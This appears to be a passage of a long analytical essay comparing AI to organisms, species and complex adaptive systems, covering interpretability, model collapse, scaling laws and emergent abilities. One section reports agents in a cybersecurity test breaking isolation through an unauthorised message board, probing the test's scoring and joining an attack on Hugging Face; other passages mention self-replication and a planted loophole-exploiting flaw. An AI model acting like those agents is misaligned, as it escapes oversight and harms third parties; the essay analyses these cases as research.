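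Olah, who has worked mostly on the mechanisms inside neural networks, called biological analogies underrated compared with those from physics in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). He spent about five years, on and off, studying a single image-recognition network, Inception V1, which has roughly 10,000 neurons, and said it made him feel like a biologist discovering new proteins. One neuron responded to cars. Olah traced its connections back to the previous layer and found that it responded to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network stored part of the information about cars among neurons that mainly detected dogs. Researchers call this superposition, and it means that a single neuron is often the wrong thing to study. They now look for "features", combinations of neurons that together represent one concept.

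Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied this approach to a language model. In one example, which Amodei describes, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that the feature for Dallas activated a feature for Texas, which together with "capital" then activated Austin. The model could have answered "Austin" without this intermediate step, simply because the two cities often appear together in text. To check that it used the step, the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Nobody had designed the intermediate step, yet the researchers could find it, change it and correctly predict the result.

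So a model whose mechanisms nobody designed can still be explained in places, though so far only in a few. In 2025 Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would make 30 million at most about 3% of the total. Researchers had also traced only a small number of circuits, the connected groups of features that carry out a task, and had done it by hand. Anthropic has tested whether such knowledge helps in practice. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several other teams found it, some of them using interpretability tools. Those teams had the advantage of knowing that there was a flaw to find.

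The strongest support for a biological approach may be that the same structures appear in both artificial networks and brains. Olah says researchers have found curve detectors in image models and monkeys. Another kind of detector, which responds to a boundary between fine and coarse detail, was found first in artificial networks and only later in mice or rats. He thinks many different systems may settle on the same useful ways of dividing up the world, but calls this "wild speculation" from a few data points.

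A model is in some ways much easier to study than an animal. Amodei urges neuroscientists to join the field because it is far easier to collect data on artificial networks than on biological ones. But models are harder to study in other ways, partly because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, so a study of its behaviour in March may not describe the system people use in April. Watching behaviour is also a poor way to detect deception, and Amodei compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him.

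Olah told his Vatican audience that his team finds internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, and said he doesn't know what this means. A state can have some of the effects of fear, such as making a model more cautious, without any feeling of fear. The finding is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that a model has an animal's interests.

### A new species, or an invasive one

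Mustafa Suleyman, who had recently become head of Microsoft's AI division, said in a 2024 TED talk that AI is best understood as something like a new "digital species". He asked listeners not to take this too literally and used the comparison to present AI systems as companions.

The claim does not work well if taken literally. Biologists often define a species of sexually reproducing animals as a group whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. The nearest equivalent in AI is a family of models with a common ancestor. Users can often merge two fine-tuned versions of the same model, but averaging the weights of two unrelated models normally produces nonsense. By this standard there are many digital species, and AI as a whole is closer to Butler's "mechanical kingdom". The barriers between these species are low, because a developer can train one model on another's answers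 however different their weights are.

Calling AI a "species" also gives us little idea of how it will treat people, because the species that live among humans range from good companions, such as dogs, to pathogens, such as the rabies virus.

Calling AI an invasive species is a more specific claim. Ecologists divide an invasion into stages: a species arrives somewhere new, establishes itself, spreads and does damage. Zebra mussels reached the Great Lakes of North America in the 1980s, probably in ships' ballast water. They bred there, spread to other waters on boats and clogged the pipes of power stations. Many introduced species die out before they spread or do damage.

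An open-weight model resembles an invasive species in some ways. It arrives when its developer publishes it, spreads as people download it, and may do damage when criminals use it. The comparison fails at establishment, which in ecology means that a population sustains itself by reproducing, without further imports. A model file does not copy itself. If people lost interest, the existing copies would stay where they were until somebody deleted them.

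Some software does establish itself. The Conficker worm, a self-copying program from 2008, was still infecting computers a decade later. An AI agent that could break into computers, copy itself and keep finding machines to run on would be invasive in the full ecological sense. The self-replication experiments that Müller and colleagues cite suggest some systems can copy themselves, but an invasive population would also have to survive outside the laboratory while people tried to remove it.

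### One individual made of people and AI

Symbionts are organisms of different species that live in close association, and a few such partnerships have become permanent. The complex cells of plants and animals began about two billion years ago, when two kinds of microbe joined. One of them became the mitochondrion, the part of the cell that supplies most of its energy. Biologists call this a major transition, in which things that once reproduced separately become parts of a whole that reproduces as one. Szathmáry, one of Boudry's opponents in PNAS, set out the idea with John Maynard Smith in 1995. The partners in a transition may be related, as when single cells formed the first many-celled bodies, or unrelated, like the two microbes.

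In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in PNAS that humans and AI might one day make such a transition. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see. AI already influences whom people meet and which jobs they get, people train AI systems that then change how people behave, and many users increasingly depend on AI for memory and decisions. Rainey and Hochberg imagine a future in which humans supply reproduction and energy while AI acts as the centre for information. Hochberg says this would not necessarily be threatening, because in earlier transitions the parts also lost their autonomy but formed more complex and stable wholes.

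In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) requires that a combination itself vary, reproduce and pass on its traits to count as a new individual. Dependence alone is not enough. Many people cannot work without their glasses, but a person and her glasses do not reproduce as a unit.

"Autogenic" means that the new component comes from within a lineage instead of joining it from outside. Most things that a lineage produces, such as tools and language, change how it evolves without becoming part of a new individual. A few start to evolve as separate lineages. Rainey notes that this has happened with cancer cells in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, which have become able to infect other animals. He is interested in the possibility that something a lineage produces could instead become part of how that lineage reproduces. People might overlook such a change with AI because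 they are used to thinking of it as a tool.

Rainey describes three routes by which AI might affect human evolution. In the first, AI systems persist and improve through retraining but do not reproduce, which he calls "persistence without descent". They may change which people have children, but a person and an AI do not reproduce as a unit. He thinks today's large language models broadly fit this description. His view is reasonable for a model that one company keeps on its own servers, but less so for open models, whose users publish modified descendants.

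In the second route, AI systems reproduce and evolve independently, then form partnerships with people, as the two ancient microbes did with each other. Rainey expects the partners to have conflicting interests and says they would need some way to police those conflicts.

The third route, which he considers the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition, does not require AI that copies itself. It depends instead on a rule for passing AI systems from parents to children. Suppose every child received an AI system derived from the ones her parents used. Families would then differ in their AI as well as their genes, and children would inherit both.

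This route is difficult because selection needs differences that last. If a company updates every family's AI to the same new model, the models no longer vary between families, so their covariance with the number of children, the first term of Price's equation, is zero. A human generation lasts about 25 years, while companies often replace their leading models within a year or two. Saved conversations and personal settings could survive the updates, so children seem more likely to inherit those than the model itself.

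Businesses may be a more realistic case. Rainey points out that they vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a company's routines, knowledge and training methods were stored in an AI system, somebody could copy that system to a new place and have it recruit new staff. The new company would then resemble its parent, as a descendant does. Markets could favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably, and employees might keep their jobs only if they followed the AI's routines. Restaurant chains already do something similar with manuals and training courses when they open a new branch, but AI could let people copy more of a business, and more exactly.

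Rainey warns that if humans and AI combined, humans could end up essential but subordinate, even though they created AI. He bases this on the merger of two microbes, in which one gave rise to the nucleus, the cell's control centre, and the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes.

This precedent is weaker than it may seem, because the mitochondrion was the partner that ended up inside the other, and on Rainey's third route that would be AI, not humanity. Rao (2026), in *Our Eukaryotic Moment*, adds that biologists still disagree about the order of events and how the nucleus formed. Neither point undermines Rainey's narrower claim that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees control to the lineage that began the process, since a different outcome in one ancient case would not supply such a guarantee.

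### What counts as one AI

All four comparisons depend on what a single AI is, and there are several candidates:

| Candidate | Does it maintain itself? | Does it reproduce? | When does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file of weights | No, people store and protect it | People copy it | When someone deletes the last copy |
| A running copy | Barely, though some agents can restart a failed program | Usually not, though some agents can start others | When it stops, though the same weights can run again |
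| A product, such as ChatGPT | No, its company repairs and updates it | Only in the sense that companies release new versions and imitations | When the company withdraws it, even if the weights survive |
| A company | Yes, it earns money and replaces its staff and machines | Not ordinarily | When it closes or another company absorbs it |

The features of an organism are divided among different entries in the table. A bacterium copies itself, acts and maintains itself, but with a model, people copy the weights, the running copy acts, and the company keeps everything going.

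Suppose a company makes a million exact copies of one model file and runs 10,000 of them. Counting the individuals is difficult in the same way as counting aspen trees. Pando, a grove in Utah, has about 47,000 trunks growing from one root system that began as a single seed. Botanists call everything that grew from the seed a genet and each trunk a ramet. In those terms, the company has one genet and a million ramets, 10,000 of which are running.

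How to count models depends on the purpose. Someone measuring how far a lineage has spread would count a million copies, though selection cannot favour one over another while they are identical. A safety tester would in effect count one model, because a fault in one file is in all of them, and testing a thousand copies reveals no more than testing one copy a thousand times. Someone estimating how much harm the model could do today would count the 10,000 running copies, each of which may have different instructions and tools.

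The aspen comparison has limits too. The trunks share water through their roots and slowly pick up different mutations, while the files share nothing after copying and stay identical unless somebody changes them. Deleting all but one of the files would lose no information. A model stored only on a backup disk could run again decades later exactly as before. The closest equivalent among living things is a seed or a spore.

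The four comparisons also concern different rows of the table. Training "grows" a file of weights. Rahwan and colleagues' methods apply to running copies and products, because a file on a disk has no behaviour. The nearest thing to a species is a family of related files. Rainey's combined individual is not in the table because it would have to include people, but his business example comes close to the last row.

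The distinction matters to an official who orders a company to shut down a dangerous model. After stopping the running copies, the company can restart them from the weights file. Even if it deletes that file, anyone who has downloaded the weights still has the model.

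## What a complex adaptive system is, and what in AI counts as one

Whether AI is a complex adaptive system depends on how people define the term, and on whether they apply it to a single model, a group of agents or the network around a model, which includes its users and rival companies. That network can still react after a model is deleted, as users move to another model and rival companies cut their prices to attract them.

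### Holland's definition

Even the 	broader term "complex system" has no standard definition. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) places complex systems between a mechanical clock, which is simple enough to predict accurately, and a roll of the dice, which nobody can predict. The narrower term "complex adaptive system" owes most to John Holland, whose 1992 essay gives such systems three properties, according to Psych Safety. Their parts adapt or learn. The behaviour of the whole arises from interactions between the parts and is not simply the sum of the parts. The parts also anticipate, acting on internal models of what is likely to happen. For example, if buyers expect an oil shortage, the price rises even if the shortage never comes.

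*Hidden order* (2014), an Inhabiting the Anthropocene post about Holland's 1995 book of that name, quotes his remark that complex adaptive systems show "coherence under change" and do so "without central direction". A city, for example, can keep its character for decades while its residents and shops come and go, even though no one directs most of what they do.

Holland (2006), in *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, listed four features instead. Large numbers of agents act at the same time. Each agent acts according to the signals it receives, uses groups of rules as reusable modules, and changes over time, usually in ways that improve its performance. The list omits anticipation, which he had called fundamental in 1992. He doubted that the field needed precise definitions, since biology advances rapidly without a sharp definition of "life" or "species".

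That is a reasonable attitude for a researcher, but a label used to justify regulation should exclude some things. Together, Holland's accounts give four conditions that a candidate can meet or fail. It must have many interacting agents, each agent must follow its own rules in response to its inputs, the agents must change those rules with experience, and no central controller may dictate the overall pattern.

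### Watches, weather and markets

*Engineering complex systems* (Ottino, 2004) uses a mechanical watch with about a thousand parts to distinguish "complicated" systems from "complex" ones. A watchmaker can understand each part on its own and rebuild the watch from them, but one key defect may stop it, because complicated systems do not adapt. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) also classes an aircraft engine as complicated.

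The weather is complex but not adaptive. Air, water and heat interact in ways that make a small disturbance grow, but they do not adjust their behaviour based on experience. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, contrasts local weather with a stock market. A forecast of rain does not affect whether it rains, but if a forecaster who correctly predicted the last crash publicly predicts another, investors may sell at once and cause it.

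Arthur (1999), in *Complexity and the Economy*, describes an example he invented to study such forecasts. Every week, 100 people decide independently whether to go to a bar called El Farol. Anyone who expects more than 60 people stays at home, and anyone who expects fewer goes. They cannot all share a correct forecast, because if everyone expects a quiet night, everyone turns up. In Arthur's computer simulation, each person had several ways of predicting attendance and used whichever had been most accurate. Average attendance soon settled at 60. About 40% of the predictions in use were above 60 and the rest were below it, but the people making the high and low predictions kept changing.

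Adaptation therefore made the average easier to predict, but not the individuals. In the early 1990s Arthur, Holland and three colleagues also built an artificial stock market in which the traders were programs that kept revising their theories about prices. When the traders revised their theories slowly, their expectations converged and the market behaved as standard economic theory predicts. When they revised them faster, the market produced bubbles, crashes and alternating periods of calm and turbulence.

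Forrest and Mitchell (2016) explain in their account of Holland's legacy that he valued such models for showing how a mechanism could produce a pattern, even if they made no detailed forecast. In this model, the same kind of trader can produce order or turbulence depending on a single setting. Calling something a complex adaptive system therefore does not establish how predictable it is, or that it cannot be managed. *Predictability, Risk and Online Management in a Complex System of Adaptive Agents* argues that a manager could steer such a system away from undesired outcomes while it is running.

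### Which part of AI is the system

Writers on AI apply the term to different things. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, applies it to the wider system of companies, institutions, markets, users and rules, in which an AI model is one component. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) also applies it to the society around a model, and acknowledges that theorists agree that agents are one kind of element in such a system but not on what the others are. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, include AI systems, their development and the environments in which people use them.

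Kolt and colleagues quote a broad definition from the economist Herbert Simon, who in 1962 called a system complex if it had many parts that "interact in a non-simple way". This definition doesn't require the parts to adapt, so more systems meet it. Kolt and colleagues also compare the sudden appearance of new abilities in AI models to water freezing at a certain temperature. Water does not learn, so even a good comparison would show only that a model is complex, not whether it is adaptive.

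The answers differ from one candidate to another:

| Candidate | Many interacting parts? | Do the parts change their rules? | Free of a central controller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained network in use | Yes, its units | No, the weights normally stay fixed | No, training has already fixed how each unit responds |
| A network during training | Yes | Yes, the weights change at every step | No, one measure of error directs every change |
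| A population of agents | Yes, if they communicate | Partly, through memories and shared files | Depends on the set-up |
| Companies, users, data and regulators | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though a few companies and governments have great influence |

### A single network

A trained network easily passes Simon's test, since a developer can know every weight and still not know what the whole will do. It fails Holland's because the way its units respond to their inputs is fixed once training ends. A chatbot can appear to learn during a conversation because the model processes the whole conversation so far before each reply, but a new conversation starts from the same weights.

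Training comes closer, because every weight changes in a way that depends on the others. But Holland meant a different kind of learning. In the programs he called classifier systems, an agent's IF/THEN rules trade with one another as in a market. Rules whose conditions are met bid for the right to send a signal. A winning rule transfers its bid to the rules whose signals triggered it, and it gains only if its own signal is later useful to other rules or brings a reward from outside. Credit for a success passes backwards through many small transfers over many rounds, and no part of the program needs information about the whole.

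Gradient descent calculates every change to a network's weights from one measure of the whole network's error. The weights adapt, but under central direction, towards a target that a developer chose.

An individual can still be a complex adaptive system. Holland counted the central nervous system as one, and a brain keeps changing its own connections as it works. A model that kept adjusting its weights during use, without a single measure of error directing every change, would be a stronger candidate than today's models, whose weights stay fixed during use.

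### Agents that respond to one another

A group of agents can adapt even if they all run on the same frozen weights. *TerraLingua* (2026) points out that because a language model's weights typically do not change during use, any growing complexity in its agents' behaviour has to come from their surroundings. For instance, the agents may remember earlier encounters or read documents that other agents wrote.

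The agents also have to affect one another. Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic agents evolved as a population, but they never communicated or traded, so they do not form a complex adaptive system in Holland's sense.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied agents that interact. In each round they paired two agents at random and asked both to pick a name from a list. The agents gained points if they picked the same name and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could remember only its own recent rounds, and the instructions did not mention a larger group. In groups ranging from 24 agents to 100 or more, nearly all the agents ended up using the same name, although nobody had chosen it for them.

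A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose there are only two names, and every agent adopts whichever one most of its last five partners used. If a share x of the group uses the first name, the chance that at least three of the five partners used it is:

f(x) = 10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵

If 60% of a large group starts with the first name, the share rises to 68%, then 81%, then 95%. If only 40% starts with it, the share falls just as quickly. A small and possibly accidental early lead therefore determines which name everyone ends up using.

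Ashery and colleagues also found that, in some cases, agents with no history chose evenly between the names when asked individually, but groups of the same agents settled on certain names much more often than others. A company that tested only one agent at a time would have missed this group preference.

The researchers then added agents that always used a different name, whatever their partners did. When there were enough of these agents, the rest of the group switched. The share needed ranged from a few per cent of the group to more than half, depending on the model and the existing convention.

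The simplified model has a threshold of this kind too. If a share c of the agents always uses the new name, the total share using it in the next round is:

c + (1 − c) × f(x)

A stubborn minority eventually converts the whole group to a new name only if it exceeds a threshold of about 16.5%. At 15%, the name never spreads to more than about a fifth of the group, while at 18% everyone eventually adopts it. Examining the agents one at a time would not reveal this threshold.

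These experiments are good evidence that language-model agents can form a small complex adaptive system. They are weaker evidence about agents doing real work, because the researchers rewarded agreement directly and it didn't matter which name the agents agreed on. In a real market, an agent may gain by disagreeing, as when a trader profits by selling before everyone else.

### A village of language models

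Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin built TerraLingua, a grid world in which agents gather and trade energy, send messages, reproduce and die. The agents can also write texts, called artifacts, which stay in the world after the agents that wrote them die. Later agents can read these texts and build on them.

The researchers set no overall goal. They report that the agents developed norms of cooperation, divided up their work, tried to set up governments and produced branching families of artifacts. The runs turned out differently, and the researchers could trace the differences to particular inventions and forms of organisation.

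Holland wrote in 2006 that no computer model had yet shown open-ended evolution, in which new forms keep appearing without the system settling down. TerraLingua is an attempt to create the conditions for it. Older artificial-life simulations often stalled because their worlds were too simple for one invention to lead to another, whereas text can describe almost anything.

But the agents had already learned from text, so Boudry's explanation of deception may apply here too. An agent that proposes a government may be continuing a familiar story about villages and councils instead of discovering a solution. Another language model, which the researchers call the AI Anthropologist, read the logs and identified the norms and institutions. It had no influence on the agents, but it learned from similar text and may tend to find the same patterns. Researchers could separate the explanations by checking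 whether the groups that formed governments survived better, and whether agents dropped the institutions that did not help.

### About 700 of 1,200 agents

The July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, which a reader of Boudry's essay cited as a case of self-preservation, is a case of collective behaviour on a much larger scale. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, described it in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

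The agents' similar training and the fact that they had the same kind of task may explain this behaviour without self-organisation. The agents did share information through a common board, much as TerraLingua's agents do through artifacts, and they acted together in a way their developer did not intend. But students who sit the same badly designed exam may all think of the same way to cheat without communicating. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring worked, and each agent could have got that motive from the task itself.

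The number of agents that joined doesn't show which explanation is right, because about 700 of the 1,200 would also have joined if each had decided independently, with a 58% chance of joining. Repeating the test would reveal more. Independent agents with the same chance of joining would produce totals that rarely strayed more than about 35 from 700. If the agents influenced one another, the totals could vary much more, perhaps with 1,100 joining in one run and 50 in another, as chance early choices spread through the group. Developers could also run the same agents without a message board, in a sealed copy of the environment, and see how many attempted the same thing.

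The most plausible reading combines the two. Shared training and a shared task explain why so many agents had a use for the same information, and the messages explain how they could pool what they found. The first part would be a fault in the individual model and its task, which a developer could look for by testing one agent, while the second would appear only in tests of a group. The agents clearly communicated, but the evidence that their organisation was more than the sum of similar decisions is still incomplete.

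### Companies, users and regulators

The wider system meets Holland's conditions much more clearly. Companies copy their rivals' successful features, users learn which requests get good answers, and officials revise their rules when something goes wrong. All of them also act on expectations. For example, a company may redesign a product because of a law that has not yet passed.

Some of the models' predictions change the outcomes they predict. Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms that estimate house prices. Buyers and sellers use the estimates, which influences sale prices, and those prices become data for the next estimates. Researchers call this performative prediction.

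Paz adds that a regulator is part of the system it regulates. He argues that when a rule applies only to certain categories of AI, companies may split a product into modules or move a function to another country so that the rule no longer applies. The companies are still complying, but the harm reappears somewhere less visible. He calls this behaviour a rational adaptation to competition.

Paz's detailed evidence, however, comes from engineering students. He studied how long chains of prerequisite courses turn a small setback, such as one failed course, into years of delay, and how students respond to the rules. He says that universities and AI are more than loosely alike, because both show non-linearity (effects out of proportion to their causes), emergence, feedback loops, strategic adaptation and path dependence (early events limit what can happen later). But tax systems and city traffic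 also have all five features, so sharing them does not show that a lesson about student dropout applies to AI companies. Paz acknowledges that nobody yet has comparable data on the effects of AI rules.

Path dependence can also be less permanent than it looks. Arthur's example was the market for online services, in which each new member made a service more attractive to others. Prodigy was first, but America Online got ahead, and in 1999 Arthur called its advantage "unassailable". America Online lost that advantage within a few years, as people moved to faster internet connections from other companies. Someone who expects today's leading AI company to stay ahead permanently may be making the same mistake.

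AI fits the definition least well on central control. Holland required "little or no" central control, according to Psych Safety, and parts of AI have more than that. Although no one runs the wider system, a handful of companies train the leading models, and any of them can change the model behind its own service for millions of users overnight. Nobody has comparable power over an ecosystem. Control is much weaker over open models, because nobody can recall the copies.

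### Training on the output of earlier models

In one of the better-studied feedback loops in the wider system, people publish text that AI models wrote, developers collect it from the internet, and the next models learn from it. Kolt and colleagues note that AI output also enters training data in less obvious ways. For example, people whom developers pay to label the data have sometimes passed the work to an AI model.

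Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested an extreme case. They trained a language model on text from an encyclopedia, trained a second model on the first one's output, and so on. The output got worse with each generation. In one example, text that started with church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours by the ninth generation.

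Rare material is lost first. Suppose a fact appears in one document in every 1,000, and each generation trains on 1,000 documents from the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of those documents will contain the fact, in which case no later model can recover it.

Keeping the original data changes the result. Imagine a very simple model that knows only people's average height. The first generation learns from 100 real people, whose heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm, so its estimate of the average is typically off by about 1 cm. Each later generation learns from 100 heights that the previous one made up. If the developer throws away the old data every time, a new error of the same size is added at each step, and after n generations the variance of the estimate (its average squared error) is:

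1 + 1 + 1 + … + 1 = n

After 100 generations the estimate is typically off by 10 cm. If the developer instead keeps all the earlier heights and adds each new batch to them, the kth batch makes up only 1/k of the total, and its error counts for correspondingly less:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The typical error then never exceeds about 1.3 cm, however many generations there are, even though real people make up a shrinking share of the data.

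*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proves that the same contrast holds for linear regression, which fits a line to data, and reports it in experiments with models of text, images and molecules. Even Shumailov and colleagues saw much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data in each round.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic in *Strong Model Collapse*. They found that when even 1% of the training data is synthetic, a model may stop improving as its training set grows. The two results are compatible, because a model that no longer benefits from extra data is not necessarily getting worse with each generation. The first result should still reassure someone who fears that AI will degrade until it is useless, but the second is a problem for a company that hopes to improve its models by collecting ever more of the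 internet.

Synthetic data can also be useful. Kolt and colleagues observe that it was central to developing reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics, a program can check each answer and discard the wrong ones, so the next model trains on better data than a random sample of the previous model's output.

Real data is harder to keep than the height example suggests. A developer can store text from before chatbots became common, but it contains nothing about later events, and it is still difficult to tell recent human writing from a model's. An archive also doesn't correct errors already in it. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a model that does legal work and is biased against consumers. If its output helps to train later models, the bias could grow stronger even though their writing remains fluent.

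The 2024 experiment followed a fixed procedure, but developers can read about model collapse and change what data they collect. Forecasting collapse is therefore a little like forecasting a quiet night at El Farol, because people who believe the forecast have a reason to act in ways that make it false.

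## What kinds of unpredictability follow, and how predictable AI has been

Someone who calls AI unpredictable may mean one of several things. For example, they may mean that people react to a forecast in ways that make it wrong, as when they hear that the El Farol bar will be quiet and decide to go, or that small measurement errors grow, as they do in weather forecasting. In each case, a forecaster can still predict something.

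### Six kinds of unpredictability

Some systems are sensitive to starting conditions, which means that a tiny difference at the start grows until it dominates the result. A standard example is a rule that turns a number x between 0 and 1 into 4x(1 − x), then does the same to the answer, and so on. The rule involves no chance. But a small error roughly doubles at each step, on average, so after n steps an error of one in a million has grown to about:

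0.000001 × 2ⁿ

This error reaches order one after about 20 steps. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps. The long-run pattern is still easy to forecast. From almost any start, the number spends a third of its time above 0.75, even if nobody can predict on which steps. Comparing AI to a complex system supports expecting this kind of unpredictability, whether or not the system's parts adapt. Comparing it to an organism also gives some support, since two seedlings with the same genes can grow differently.

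In a cascade, one failure causes others. Kolt and colleagues give the example of power cuts that bring down internet connections, which then cause more power cuts. If each failure causes r others on average, and r is below 1, the mean total is:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The mean total is 10 failures if r is 0.9 and 100 if r is 0.99. An engineer who measures r as 0.9 when it is 0.99 is off by less than 10%, but her forecast of the mean total will be a tenth of the correct figure. Totals also vary widely around the mean. If the number of failures each one directly causes follows a Poisson distribution (the usual one for independent rare events), then at r = 0.9 about 41% of failures cause no others, and the standard deviation of the total is 30. An engineer may still be able to forecast which connections would lower r the most if cut.

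Cascades depend on a network. Copies of one AI model can also fail together because they share a flaw, without one failure causing another.

A heavy tail makes the total hard to forecast even when accidents are independent. Suppose the smallest accident costs 1 unit, and the chance that an accident costs more than x is:

P(cost > x) = x^(−1.1)

The worst 1% of accidents then account for about two-thirds of the damage, whereas the tallest 1% of people account for only slightly more than 1% of everyone's combined height. A decade of low losses may only mean that the worst accident hasn't happened yet. An insurer who knew the exponent could still forecast relative frequencies, since accidents ten times as costly would be about 13 times as rare. Cascades also produce heavy tails when r is close to 1, so the network comparison supports expecting them too. But Kolt and colleagues' example of a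 malfunctioning AI system at a wastewater plant is hypothetical, so it can't show how heavy the tail is for AI.

With path dependence, uncertainty shrinks over time. Suppose an urn contains one red ball and one blue, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls will eventually settle, but at the start it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Once the urn holds 100 balls, 70 of them red, the final share will very probably lie between 60% and 80%. An official who waits can therefore make a much better forecast, but by then the outcome may be hard to change. The evolutionary and network comparisons both support path dependence. In evolution, a lineage can only modify what it has inherited.

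A forecast can still be correct when people react to it. Suppose there would be 100 accidents next year if nobody expected any, and that every two accidents in an official forecast prompt enough precautions to prevent one. A forecast of F accidents then leads to 100 − F/2. If officials forecast 100, there will be 50, but if they forecast 67, there will be about 67. Officials need to know how strongly people will react to find that number. Forecasts change outcomes in this way only in systems with adaptive parts, so comparing AI to the weather or to freezing water gives no reason to expect this problem.

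The hardest outcomes to forecast are those nobody has thought of, because a forecaster can't give a probability to something that is not on her list. The evolutionary comparison most directly supports expecting this kind of surprise, as with the parasites in Tierra. AI has produced examples too. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on OpenAI's GPT-3. Players found inputs that made it discuss any topic, so a product for one purpose gave access to everything the model could do.

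The rate at which new kinds of events appear may still be predictable. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good showed that the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past observations that are the only one of their kind. If an official has 1,000 incident reports and 50 of them are the only one of their kind, about 5% of reports in the near future should be of new kinds. The estimate doesn't show what the new kinds will be, and it becomes unreliable if the technology changes quickly.

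### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

One quantity in AI development has been remarkably predictable. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that loss falls as a power of the model's size, and also of the amount of data and computation. For size, the law is:

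L(N) = (N / c)^α

N is the number of weights, c is a constant and α is a small negative number. If α were −0.08, a model ten times as large would have a loss about 17% lower, however large the first model was. Researchers call such formulas scaling laws. According to Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, measured losses deviate only slightly from the law over several orders of magnitude if developers increase model size, training data and computation together. A developer can therefore train small models, fit a curve to their losses and estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying for it.

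Customers care about what a model can do, however, and Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that particular abilities could appear abruptly while loss fell smoothly. They compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. One with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Such a jump barely changes average loss because addition is a tiny part of what a model learns. If one token in a million belongs to the answer to a sum, a model could go from guessing digits at random to perfect addition while its average loss fell by only about 0.000002.

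*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and concluded that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. It listed dozens of cases, including a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on this test, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a later model of a broadly similar design, beat chance once it had 540 billion weights, so a larger model was enough without a major change in design.

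Wei and colleagues did not think each ability had a fixed threshold, because better data or training might let a smaller model acquire it. They also warned that some of the jumps might come from scoring methods that gave no credit for partly correct answers.

### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) turned that warning into a general explanation. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model has the same independent chance p of getting each token right. The chance of getting the whole answer right is then p¹⁰, while the average number of wrong tokens is 10 × (1 − p).

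| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The model improves steadily in the first and third columns, but in the middle column it appears to have no ability at first and then to acquire it quickly. A small test makes early ability even harder to detect. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will score zero on a test of 100 questions about nine times out of ten, the same score as a model that can't do the task at all.

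When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits, the jumps became smooth curves. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave full credit if the model ranked the right option first and none otherwise. They also created apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

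The critique explains many of the jumps, but sometimes the strict score is the one that matters. A cyberattack with ten necessary steps fails if any step fails, so its success rate would follow the middle column of the table. The critique helps predict such an attack only if somebody has been measuring success at each step. It also doesn't cover every case. Wei and colleagues had found that, on six of their tasks, loss was already improving while the strict scores were flat, but they could not tell from this at what scale the scores would rise. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the critique had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

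### Where smoother scores have not been enough

Scoring is probably not the only reason test results are hard to forecast from loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to extrapolate. Results on the others were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, got worse with scale or changed direction.

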